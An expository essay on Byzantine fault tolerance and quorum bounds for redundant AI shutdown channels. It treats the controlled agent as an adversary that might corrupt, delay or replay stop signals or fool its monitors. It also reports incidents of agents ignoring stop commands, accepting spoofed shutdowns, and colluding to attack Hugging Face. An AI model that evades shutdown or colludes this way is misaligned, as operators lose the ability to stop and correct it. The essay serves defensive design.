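# Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation when the controlled agent chooses which channels to corrupt

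## Redundant shutdown channels and the ways they can fail

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep reaching correct decisions while some of its parts malfunction in arbitrary ways, including by sending false or contradictory messages. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Robust aggregation is a related idea from statistics. It combines many measurements, for example by taking their median, so that a few bad ones cannot move the result far from the truth.

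Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation are both relevant to switching off an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, with access to things like files, email accounts and other computers. An operator who can send the stop order along only one path loses control when that path fails. With several paths and a sensible rule for combining the signals that arrive, the system can lose a few paths and still work, and theorems give the exact number it can lose. But the theorems assume a limit on how many paths have gone bad. Engineers first made that assumption about worn-out hardware and hostile outsiders. An agent trying to keep running might itself choose which paths to corrupt, and when.

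### The parts of the arrangement

The agent is the system that is supposed to stop, and the operator is the person or team entitled to order the stop. A channel is one path by which a command or a reading travels from its source to whatever acts on it. The channels end at the aggregator, which means both the rule for turning many channel outputs into one decision and the device that runs the rule. The actuator carries out the decision, for instance by killing a process, revoking a password or cutting the power.

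Shutdown systems in chemical plants have much the same structure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt escalators, process plants, trains and AI systems, describes a plant's automatic shutdown layer as sensors, logic and valves that together bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold.

The running example is an agent on rented servers whose operator has seven channels to the aggregator: the office network, a mobile network, a satellite link, a radio link, a leased line into the data centre, the server company's management console, and a telephone call to a technician on duty. The channels can carry a command, with each delivering either "stop" or nothing. Alternatively, they can carry readings from seven monitors that watch the agent. Each monitor sends a risk score between 0 and 100, and the aggregator orders a stop if the combined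 score passes some limit. The number of channels, n, is 7, and f is the largest number of corrupted channels that the designer assumes.

Voting over duplicated parts is an old method. Apart from using circuits that never fail, Lamport and colleagues knew of no way to build a reliable computer except to have several processors compute the same result and take the majority. They also warned that duplicating the inputs is not enough, because the voting processors must all use the same data. A faulty input unit can put a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The seven-channel example avoids this problem as long as one trusted device counts all the votes. If the designer installs several devices to avoid depending on one, the problem returns, and a simple majority of honest devices is no longer enough unless messages carry signatures.

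### Omission faults and Byzantine faults

Distributed computing distinguishes omission faults, in which a channel loses or delays messages but never alters or invents them, from Byzantine faults, in which a channel may do anything, including delivering different messages to different receivers. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer ranked four kinds of processor failure from least to most destructive: halting, dropping messages, behaving arbitrarily but without the ability to forge another processor's signature, and behaving arbitrarily where no signatures exist. For each kind, they asked for the maximum number of faults that any protocol can survive.

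The definitions concern processors, but they mostly carry over to shutdown channels, which are communication lines. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that when messages are unsigned, a receiver cannot tell a faulty line from a faulty processor at the other end, so both count toward the same limit on faults. When messages are signed, a faulty line that cannot forge signatures can do no more damage than a missing line.

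In the example, an omission fault on the satellite link leaves six working channels and introduces no false information. A Byzantine fault on the same link might block a real stop order, forge one, or report a risk score of 3 to one device and 97 to another. Some recent protocols count the two kinds of fault separately. *OmniBA* (Kamp, Loss and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for n parties that works whenever 2t + s + r < n, where t parties are Byzantine, s fail to send and r fail to receive, so a Byzantine party counts twice as much toward the limit as one that only fails to send.

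Systems that only have to tolerate omission faults need far fewer resources. Lamport and colleagues observed that engineers often assume a computer may fail to answer but will never answer wrongly, and thought this assumption unacceptable where a system needs extremely high reliability.

### Missed and false shutdown

Redundant shutdown channels can fail in two ways. In a missed shutdown, the operator orders a stop but the agent keeps running. In a false shutdown, the agent stops although no authorised person ordered it to.

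In February 2026, a shutdown was missed after Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email inbox and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, which condenses a long conversation to save space, and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Yue could not halt it from her phone. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agent was trying to avoid shutdown. The phone channel failed because it sent the stop commands to the agent itself, making the agent its own actuator, while the channel that worked acted on the machine running the agent.

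*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent accepted a false shutdown request. Researchers tested a group of agents that took requests over the chat service Discord. One researcher, who did not own the agent called Ash, adopted the owner's display name. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. There Ash accepted the display name and complied with a request to shut the system down. It also deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

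Adding a shutdown channel helps against lost messages but may hurt against forged ones, to a degree that depends on the aggregator's rule. Suppose the aggregator stops the agent when at least k of seven channels deliver a stop order. An attacker must then forge k orders to cause a false shutdown, or silence 8 − k channels to block a real one. With k = 1, one forgery stops the agent, and only the loss of all seven channels can keep it running against orders. With k = 7, a false shutdown takes seven forgeries, and losing one channel is enough to block a real one. A majority rule, k = 4, requires four corrupted channels for either error. Because the two numbers always add up to eight, raising k by one means that a false shutdown takes one more corrupted channel and a missed shutdown takes one fewer.

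If the designer could rule out all faults except omissions, k = 1 would be the obvious choice, because no channel could send a false stop signal. This assumes that silence means "carry on". Many plants use the opposite convention, and Perez notes that in a common fail-safe design, a loss of power or signal drives the process towards its safe state. A signed licence to run that expires unless somebody renews it does the same for an agent. Under this convention, lost messages cause false shutdowns instead of missed ones.

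Accepting any number of false shutdowns is not a safe policy, because stopping can itself do harm. An abrupt halt in a chemical plant may release the gas that the halt was meant to contain. Washington's transit authority once left the emergency stop buttons on its escalators unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

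Redundant channels also can't help, however many there are, if nobody gives the shutdown order. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked stop button, which worked as far as anyone knows, and the man died ten days later.

### Why an agent might interfere with the signal

The usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to protect their own operation and can interfere with their shutdown even if they have no fear of death. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this argument, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reconstructs and criticises their version. An agent in a small virtual world can move into a right-hand room, a left-hand room or a shutdown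 state, and the right-hand room keeps the most options open. Under most ways of assigning rewards in that world, going right is at least as likely to be the best move as going left, and going left is at least as likely to be the best move as shutting down. The paper's criticism is that Turner and colleagues give little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes a more general route through the structure of an agent's preferences. Picture a button that turns the agent off. The agent can leave it alone, and then expects somebody to press it with probability p. It can try to prevent the press, which makes p smaller, or try to cause one, which makes p larger. Write U for the future the agent expects if the button stays unpressed and P for the future it expects after a press. Leaving the button alone amounts to the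 gamble

pP + (1 − p)U,

and the other two actions are the same gamble with a different p. An agent that prefers U to P wants p as small as possible and will try to prevent the press. An agent that prefers P to U will try to bring it about. This is the first of Thornley's three theorems, in outline. It holds for agents that

- think at least one step ahead;
- have transitive preferences, which do not shift with the other options on offer;
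- prefer better odds of a better outcome;
- do not mind how probability is divided among outcomes they rank as equal;
- do not care, for its own sake, whether they have tampered with the button.

An agent with no preference between U and P would have no such motive, but the second theorem shows why it is hard to make a useful agent like that. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers from zero to five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Then it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, and two in a long run to two in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so of the 36 possible pairs, at most 6 are ties, and the agent has a preference in the rest. The argument also assumes completeness,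 meaning that the agent can rank any two outcomes, if only as equal. Thornley has been exploring whether training could produce useful agents that lack it.

The third theorem shows that an agent that will ever give up some success now for more success later will, in some cases, also give up success now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent, the more success it will give up now.

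For shutdown channels, the symmetry of these results matters as much as their generality, because an agent that preferred to be off would have a reason to forge a stop order. A designer therefore has to consider that the agent might cause false shutdowns as well as missed ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely Thornley's results apply, not the mathematics behind them. He argues against the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would obey a stop order when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. His example is his dog, which would rather eat the foul things it picks up on walks but, when told to drop them, prefers to drop them and does. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may end badly, which lowers the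 value of U. It also makes tampering a form of disobedience, so an agent that cares at all about what people want is no longer indifferent to tampering, and one of the theorem's conditions fails.

Thorstad has a similar complaint about instrumental convergence. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals while conflicting with others, such as respect for human wishes, so we can't infer how the agent will behave without specifying its goals and how much each weighs. Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training leaves an agent equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

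Thornley had already considered training an aversion to button-tampering, but argued that nobody can yet predict or explain the behaviour of these systems well enough to be confident that the aversion would be sufficiently general and strong. Thorstad replies that the special training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment.

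Thorstad seems to have the stronger argument on the existential claim, because that claim depends on what the agent cares about, which the theorems do not specify. The designer of a shutdown arrangement needs only a much weaker claim. Thorstad does not expect his opponents or allies to deny that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will, and an ordinary missed shutdown is bad enough to design against. Timing also weakens the dog example here. Thorstad's agent reconsiders when the request arrives, but an agent that wanted to disable a channel would do best to act before any request, when it is in the position that Thornley's first theorem describes. A respectful agent might hold back then too, but the dog example does not settle whether it would.

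### Where the corruption comes from

Lamport and colleagues distinguished random malfunction from what they called malicious intelligence, using message signatures as their example. A signature made by multiplying by a secret number is enough to guard against a malfunctioning processor, which is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by accident. Guarding against a person who is trying to disrupt the system is a problem in cryptography.

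Choosing f is easiest when channels fail at random. If each of the seven channels fails one per cent of the time, independently of the others, then four or more are down together about one time in three million, and a designer can use maintenance records to justify assuming f = 3. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If a single common cause, such as a power cut, takes out all seven channels one time in a thousand, the risk grows about three-thousandfold.

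There is no failure rate to look up for an outside attacker. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez reports that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually defend against such attackers with diversity, giving each machine different software and a different administrator password so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest. The justification for f then depends on how much work an intruder can do.

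A capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it, unlike a train, which, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through momentum. The agent may be able to read the documentation of its own shutdown arrangement, and it is present the whole time, so it can wait. If the channels carry readings of its behaviour, it can change all seven at once by behaving differently, without tampering with any of them. A designer also can't count on separate agents staying isolated. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

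Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until conventional software executes it, so an agent can reach only what that software's permissions allow. This suggests that f might be estimated from an inventory of the agent's access, if anyone could be sure the inventory was complete.

A theorem that assumes at most f = 3 of seven channels are corrupted holds regardless of why the designer chose that limit. Failure records can justify a limit for equipment that wears out, and the cost of a break-in can perhaps justify one for an outside attacker. When the adversary is the agent that the channels are meant to stop, it is unclear what would justify any particular value of f.

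## Why agreement among parties that may lie needs more than three times as many parties as liars

If one trusted device counts the votes from seven channels, a majority rule can survive three corrupted channels. But an agent that takes over that device doesn't need to corrupt any channels. A designer might therefore install several aggregators, each able to act alone, for instance by cutting the power to its own group of the agent's servers. The aggregators then have to act together, because if one cuts the power and another does not, part of the agent keeps running, perhaps with a task half finished.

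In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that when messages are unsigned, n parties can agree despite f liars if and only if n is at least 3f + 1, so an honest majority is not enough. Lamport later recalled, in a note on the paper, that people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

### The Byzantine generals problem

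Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single party sending a single order. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and up to f of the n generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

A loyal (or honest) party follows the protocol, and a traitor (or liar) has a Byzantine fault. When the commander is loyal, the second condition implies the first, so the first matters only when the commander is a traitor. In a shutdown system, the commander might be the operator's console, which could send different orders to different aggregators if the agent has broken into it or its hardware is failing.

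The parties can also use a solution to the commander problem to agree on a set of readings. Each party takes a turn as commander and announces its own reading. At the end, all the honest parties hold the same list, which includes the reading each honest party announced. Applying any fixed rule to that list, such as taking the median, then gives them all the same result.

The 3f + 1 bound applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. The receiver of an oral message knows who sent it and can detect when an expected message is missing, and nobody can interfere with messages between two honest parties. But the sender controls the contents, so a party that passes on an order can misreport it.

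### Three parties and one liar

Suppose a console sends orders to two aggregators, A and B, which then report to each other what they received. A receives "stop" from the console, and B reports to A that it received "carry on".

If the console is honest and sent "stop" to both A and B, and B is lying, then A must stop, because an honest aggregator has to obey an honest console. But the console may instead be lying. It may have sent "stop" to A and "carry on" to B, and B passed its order on truthfully. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must stop in both.

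When the console lies, B receives "carry on" from the console and a report of "stop" from A. B would receive the same messages if the console were honest and A were lying, and in that case B would have to carry on. So B carries on while A stops, although both are honest.

Lamport and colleagues told readers to distrust this sort of informal argument because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The conclusion here is correct, but the argument covers only one exchange of reports. A protocol might run for many rounds and ask questions designed to expose the liar, so a full proof has to show that a liar can sustain its lie against any protocol.

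*Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) explains in detail a short proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt. Suppose some protocol works for a console and two aggregators, A and B, with one liar among the three. Take two copies of each machine and connect the six in a ring, in the order console, A, B′, console′, A′, B. Every machine then has the same two kinds of neighbour it would have in a three-party system, so it can run the protocol as usual. Give the console the order "stop" and console′ the order "carry on", and start all six machines.

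Nobody designed the protocol for a ring of six, but each neighbouring pair receives the same messages as it would in some three-party system with a liar:

- The console and A behave as if both were honest and a lying B were simulating the other four machines. An honest A obeys an honest console, so A stops.
- Console′ and B′ behave as if both were honest and a lying A were simulating the other four. So B′ carries on.
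- A and B′ behave as if both were honest and a lying console were simulating the other four. Honest aggregators obey the same order, so A and B′ must do the same thing.

These three results contradict each other, so the protocol cannot exist. The liar only has to run four copies of the protocol's own code and pass the messages along. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n≤3f is the adversary can easily simulate* (2019), a post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, states the theorem for any adversary that can simulate n + f parties. The theorem also holds for randomised protocols, even if they are allowed a small constant probability of error.

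The limit for larger systems follows by grouping parties together. Suppose a protocol let six parties tolerate two liars. Three machines could then run it, with each machine simulating two parties and each honest machine obeying whatever order its simulated lieutenants settle on. One lying machine would corrupt only two simulated parties, which the protocol can tolerate, so the three machines would reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible. The same construction works for any f, with each machine simulating f of the 3f parties, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

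Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help either. In a version considered by Lamport and colleagues, a commander orders a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time ordered. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could use it to send plain orders, with 1:00 meaning "attack" and 2:00 meaning "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose time is 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other has not made one. Two loyal lieutenants whose times differ by at most ten minutes cannot make opposite decisions, so they would have solved the original problem.

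Aggregators whose risk scores need only roughly match therefore face the same limit. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of work by the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and collaborators, describes how this limit kept appearing in other problems, including keeping clocks synchronised. This led researchers to look for a general proof.

### How four parties tolerate one liar

Lamport and colleagues' oral-messages algorithm for a console and three aggregators has two rounds. The console sends its order to each aggregator, and each aggregator then tells the other two what it received. If a message is missing, the aggregator uses a default order in its place. Each aggregator then has one direct order and two relayed ones, and obeys the majority. The table shows one run in which aggregator C lies and another in which the console lies.

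| Liar | Honest aggregator | Order from the console | Orders relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | stop | stop (from B), carry on (from C) | stop |
| C | B | stop | stop (from A), carry on (from C) | stop |
| Console | A | stop | carry on (from B), stop (from C) | stop |
| Console | B | carry on | stop (from A), stop (from C) | stop |
| Console | C | stop | stop (from A), carry on (from B) | stop |

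When C lies, A and B each hold two truthful copies of the order, a majority whatever C sends. When the console lies, all three aggregators are honest and report truthfully, so they end up with the same three orders. B stops although the console told it to carry on, which the conditions allow because they require obedience only to an honest console.

To tolerate more than one liar, the aggregators have to check the relayed orders too. In the version for two liars, each aggregator relays the order it received by acting as commander in the one-liar algorithm. In general, the algorithm for f liars uses the algorithm for f − 1 liars to relay orders, and when f = 0 each receiver accepts the order it receives.

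The proof that 3f + 1 parties are enough is by induction and starts with the case where the commander is honest. Lamport and colleagues show that in this case the level-m algorithm delivers the order correctly despite k liars whenever n > 2k + m. This holds for m = 0 because every lieutenant believes the commander. For larger m, removing the commander leaves n − 1 parties, and n − 1 > 2k + (m − 1), so the level-(m − 1) algorithm relays every honest lieutenant's order correctly. Since n − 1 is also more than 2k, most of the lieutenants are honest, and the majority order is correct. Setting both k and m equal to f gives the condition n > 3f.

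If the commander is lying, at most f − 1 lieutenants are. There are more than 3f − 1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(f − 1), so the algorithm for f − 1 liars works among them. The honest lieutenants therefore get the same list of orders and take the same majority.

Seven parties can thus tolerate at most two liars. To reach agreement, they send 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. Later protocols need fewer messages, but Fischer and Lynch proved that any protocol that tolerates f liars must sometimes wait for an order to pass from the commander through f lieutenants.

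### Groups that share an honest member

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) derives the same bound more briefly by counting replies. It considers a service that runs on n computers, any f of which may be faulty. Because the faulty computers may never reply, the service must be able to proceed after n − f replies.

Two groups of n − f parties have at least n − 2f members in common. Up to f of the shared members may be liars, so the groups are certain to share an honest member only if n − 3f is at least 1. With n = 3f + 1, each group has 2f + 1 members, and the overlap is at least

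(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1.

A quorum is a group of parties large enough for the system to act on its vote. Suppose seven aggregators, at most two of them liars, vote on whether to stop or carry on, and the system acts once five agree. If five voted to stop and five voted to carry on, at least three aggregators would have voted both ways. At least one of those three would be honest, and honest aggregators never vote twice, so both decisions can't pass. With six aggregators and two possible liars, the system would have to act on four votes, because the liars might not vote. Two groups of four might share only the two liars, so both decisions could pass.

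One honest member shared by two groups prevents contradictory decisions, but it may not be enough to retrieve a stored order. Suppose the operator leaves a "stop" order with five of seven aggregators, and another device later asks five of them for the latest order. If the order carries the operator's signature, one genuine copy is enough. Without a signature, a single honest reply may be outnumbered by two false ones. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) showed that unsigned data needs overlaps of at least 2f + 1, so that honest members outnumber liars in every overlap, and that this requires n > 4f. With f = 2, the system needs at least nine aggregators instead of seven.

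### What signatures change

The argument against three parties depends on the sender being able to lie, the receivers having to agree with each other, and the messages being unsigned. If the console could not lie, A could obey it and ignore B, and the only problem left would be getting the order from one trusted end to the other. If A and B did not have to act alike, A could also obey the console, because nothing would be required of A when the console lied. If the messages were signed, B could not invent an order that the console never gave, which would remove the ambiguity.

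Signed messages let three parties tolerate one liar. A ignores B's report unless it carries the console's signature. If a signed report contradicts the order A received, the console has signed two conflicting orders and must be the liar. A and B exchange their signed orders, so both hold the same pair and apply the same rule to it, such as stopping whenever the orders conflict.

Lamport and colleagues' general version works for any number f of traitors. A lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and sends it to everyone who has not yet signed, until the order carries the signatures of the commander and f lieutenants. If the commander is loyal, the traitors cannot forge a second order, and every loyal lieutenant obeys the real one. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are too, so any order signed by f lieutenants has passed through a loyal one, who made sure that everyone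 else received it. A loyal lieutenant who receives a new order with fewer signatures passes it on. All loyal lieutenants therefore collect the same set of orders and reach the same decision by applying the same rule.

Voting still needs an honest majority, even with signatures. For parties that each start with their own value, *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) states that protocols with signatures can tolerate any number of liars below half of the parties, but no more. Suppose that two of four monitors start with "danger", the other two start with "safe", and all four follow the protocol. If either pair were lying, the other pair would have to settle on the value they both started with. No monitor can tell whether the other pair is lying, so each pair keeps its own value and they disagree, even though all four are honest. Signatures don't help here because nobody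 has forged anything. With signatures, seven voting parties can tolerate three liars, up from two without them.

The improvement depends on how the system handles its keys. In the six-machine proof, the liar has to simulate honest parties, which Roughgarden shows it cannot do if they sign their messages with keys it does not have. If the agent copies an aggregator's private key, that aggregator counts towards f even though its hardware works. An agent that has recorded a genuine signed "carry on" could also send it again later. To prevent this, Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages so that nobody signs the same one twice.

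### When messages can arrive late

Signatures reduce the number of parties needed only if messages arrive within a known time. Otherwise, agreement still requires n > 3f. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) sets out a proof by Dwork and colleagues. The proof divides 3f parties into three groups of f, called A, B and C. The parties in A start with "stop", those in C start with "carry on", and all those in B are liars. The adversary delays every message between A and C.

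A cannot rule out that C has crashed, so a protocol that tolerates f faults cannot make A wait for C forever. The liars in B behave towards A as if they had started with "stop", so A decides to stop. They behave towards C as if they had started with "carry on", so C carries on. The liars can do this using only their own keys. A and C can compare the signatures only after both have acted.

*On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026) proves the same bound, also with signatures, for a shared service that issues timestamps. The liars take part in one exchange, reset themselves to their starting state, which signatures cannot prevent, and then take part in another exchange as if the first had never happened.

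The system in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses 3f + 1 computers, even though it signs messages, because it was built for networks with no known limit on delays. Castro and Liskov considered it dangerous to rely on time limits in a system that may be under attack. An attacker can slow down honest machines until the others take them for faulty and exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of a machine. A designer who uses signatures to get by with 2f + 1 aggregators therefore also assumes that the agent cannot delay messages between them.

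Some protocols need more than 3f + 1 parties. In many protocols for networks with unpredictable delays, each party sends a message, waits for n − f messages from the current round, and then starts the next round. Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025) proved in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* that no protocol of this form can reach agreement in a bounded expected number of rounds when n is more than 3f but at most 5f. For f = 2, a designer who wants that bound needs either at least eleven aggregators or a more complicated protocol.

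### Whom the guarantee covers

Both conditions of the Byzantine generals problem apply only to honest parties. Pease and colleagues point out that a protocol can meet them without revealing who the liars are, and that the agreed list may contain any value for a liar, provided that every honest party has the same one. All the honest aggregators could therefore agree on a meaningless risk score from a corrupted monitor. The rule that combines the readings must limit the effect of that score.

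The conditions also place no limit on what a liar does after the honest parties have agreed. Suppose seven aggregators each control the power to one group of servers, and two of the aggregators are corrupted. If the honest aggregators agree to cut the power, five groups shut down, but the other two may keep running. It would be safer for a single actuator to cut the power to every server once it receives the command from f + 1 aggregators, here three. At least one of any three aggregators is honest, and the five honest ones can trigger the cut without the other two. But this works only if the actuator is honest too, because a corrupted actuator can leave the agent running even after the aggregators agree.

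## How many channels a trusted sender and receiver need

Several aggregators that must act alike even when the operator's console is corrupted need n > 3f. Many shutdown lines are simpler. If the console is trusted, and a single trusted device both counts the orders and cuts the power, no agreement between aggregators is needed. The order only has to get from the console to the device despite f corrupted channels, which takes 2f + 1 channels if orders are unsigned and f + 1 if they are signed.

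### Unsigned stop orders

Suppose at most f of the n channels are corrupted. The console sends "stop" on all n channels to order a stop, and sends nothing otherwise. The aggregator cuts the power once f + 1 different channels have delivered the order. If the operator hasn't ordered a stop, only corrupted channels can deliver one, and there are too few of them to reach f + 1. If the operator has ordered a stop, at least n − f honest channels deliver it. When n = 2f + 1, n − f equals f + 1, which is just enough to cut the power.

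No rule works with 2f channels if f of them can be corrupted. In one case, the operator orders a stop, but the second half of the channels are corrupted and deliver nothing. In the other, the operator orders nothing, but the first half are corrupted and deliver a forged stop order. The aggregator receives the same thing both times, "stop" from the first half and nothing from the second, so whatever it does is wrong in one of the two cases.

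Having 2f channels isn't enough, even if the aggregator can send questions back to the console and a small chance of error is acceptable. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) cites a theorem by Franklin and Wright for this case. If the message is one of M equally likely possibilities, an adversary that controls f of the channels can make any protocol fail with a probability of at least ½(1 − 1/M), which is a quarter for a choice between "stop" and "carry on". The adversary uses its half of the channels to imitate a second console sending a random message. The two messages match with probability 1/M, and otherwise the aggregator can only guess which console is real.

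A designer with more than 2f + 1 channels can choose which error to guard against more heavily, because any threshold from f + 1 to n − f works. With seven channels and f = 2, the aggregator could require three, four or five copies before acting. A lower threshold guards better against missed shutdowns, and a higher one guards better against false shutdowns.

Tolerating a channel that can only lose messages requires fewer additional channels than tolerating a Byzantine one. With t Byzantine channels and s that only lose messages, the threshold must be more than t and at most n − t − s, so n must be at least 2t + s + 1. Each Byzantine channel counts twice, as in the OmniBA protocol. Seven channels are therefore enough to tolerate four faulty ones, provided that two of the four can only lose messages.

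These counts assume that the aggregator can identify which channel delivered each copy. If one corrupted channel could make its messages appear to come from other channels, it could supply all f + 1 copies by itself.

### Channels that share equipment

Seven channels that look separate on a diagram may share equipment. Suppose the office network, the leased line and the server company's management console all pass through one router in the data centre. An attacker who takes over that router controls three of the seven channels and needs only one more to defeat a majority rule in either direction.

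*On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2025) treats the general case, in which messages pass through a network of relays and up to f relays are Byzantine. Unsigned messages get through reliably if and only if cutting every route from sender to receiver requires removing more than 2f relays. In the example, removing the router and the four remaining channels cuts every route. That is five removals, so the seven channels tolerate f = 2, not f = 3.

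To get even that much, the aggregator must count the three channels behind the router as one vote. A protocol by Maurer and colleagues, which Bonomi and colleagues build on, does this by recording each message's route. Each relay that receives a message adds the name of the neighbour that sent it. A forged order always carries the name of at least one corrupted relay, because the first honest machine to receive it from a corrupted one adds that name. Some set of f names therefore covers all the forged copies, meaning that each copy carries at least one of those names. The aggregator accepts an order only when no set of f names covers all the copies it holds. Copies that came through the shared router all carry its name, so they count as one vote.

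The same condition applies when links lose messages or relays are slow, as long as the routes keep becoming available again. But this guarantees only that the order arrives eventually, which may be too late for a shutdown. Bonomi and colleagues give a time limit for networks with reliable links and prompt relays. If splitting the network always requires removing at least 2f + 1 machines, the order arrives within n − (2f + 1) steps, where n is the number of machines. For twelve machines and f = 2, that is seven steps.

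### Readings that arrive late or not at all

The rule for stop orders has two advantages that a rule for readings may lack. Uncorrupted copies of an order are identical, so the aggregator can look for matches. If too few copies match, the aggregator can keep waiting, because carrying on is right when nobody has ordered a stop.

Seven monitors will rarely send identical risk scores, even if all seven are honest, so the aggregator has to combine whatever scores arrive. If f of the n channels are corrupted, it can count on receiving only n − f replies. Castro and Liskov point out that the f missing replies may come from honest senders that are slow, in which case the replies that did arrive include all f false ones and only n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

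With seven monitors and f = 2, the aggregator acts on five scores, of which at least three are honest. With f = 3, it acts on four, and three of them may be false. So although seven channels could carry a stop order past three corrupted ones, they can give an honest majority of readings against only two.

If honest replies are certain to match, the rule that needs fewer channels works for replies too. In Castro and Liskov's system, honest computers start in the same state and carry out the same operations, so they all return the same result. A client accepts a result once f + 1 computers have sent it, since at least one of them must be honest. The computers still need n > 3f to agree on the order of the operations.

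A firm deadline also brings the number of channels needed for readings back down to 2f + 1. If every honest reading arrives within, say, two seconds, then any reading still missing after that belongs to a corrupted channel. With m readings missing, at most f − m of those that arrived are false and at least n − f are honest, so honest readings are in the majority whenever n is at least 2f + 1. But this fails if the agent can delay honest channels, so any channel it can hold up past the deadline has to count towards f, even if the agent can't read or change what the channel carries.

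Delay matters less for stop orders, but it still matters. With exactly 2f + 1 channels and f of them blocked, the aggregator needs a copy from every honest channel, so the slowest one determines when the agent stops. Each additional channel lets the aggregator act without waiting for one more of the slowest honest channels.

### Signed stop orders

If the console signs its orders and the aggregator checks the signature, the aggregator needs only one valid copy. A corrupted channel can block or delay an order but cannot forge one. One honest channel is therefore enough, so n = f + 1. With only f channels, the adversary could block them all. Bonomi and colleagues give the corresponding result for networks of relays, where some route must remain after any f relays are removed, rather than any 2f.

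| What the channels carry | When the aggregator acts | Channels needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Corrupted channels that seven can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stop orders | on one valid copy | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Unsigned stop orders | on f + 1 matching copies | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Readings with no firm deadline | on a majority of whichever n − f arrive | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 |

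Signing reduces the number of channels needed but makes the system depend on one key. An attacker needs f + 1 corrupted channels to cause a false shutdown without signatures, but only the signing key and any one channel with them. Someone who steals the key still can't cause a missed shutdown, as long as the key is used only to sign stop orders.

Signed orders also need a serial number or an expiry time, so that nobody can replay a "stop" order from last month's drill. The aggregator has to be a device outside the agent's control, because an agent that checks the signature itself can ignore a valid order.

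### Keeping an order secret

An operator may also want to hide an order from the agent, which could use the remaining seconds to copy itself elsewhere or attack the aggregator if it overheard "stop" on a corrupted channel. Encryption is the usual remedy, but it requires the two ends to have keys already and the adversary to be unable to break the cipher. Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung asked how many channels would be enough without either assumption, a problem called secure message transmission. The adversary has unlimited computing power and can read and alter everything on f channels, yet the message must arrive correctly and the adversary must learn nothing about it.

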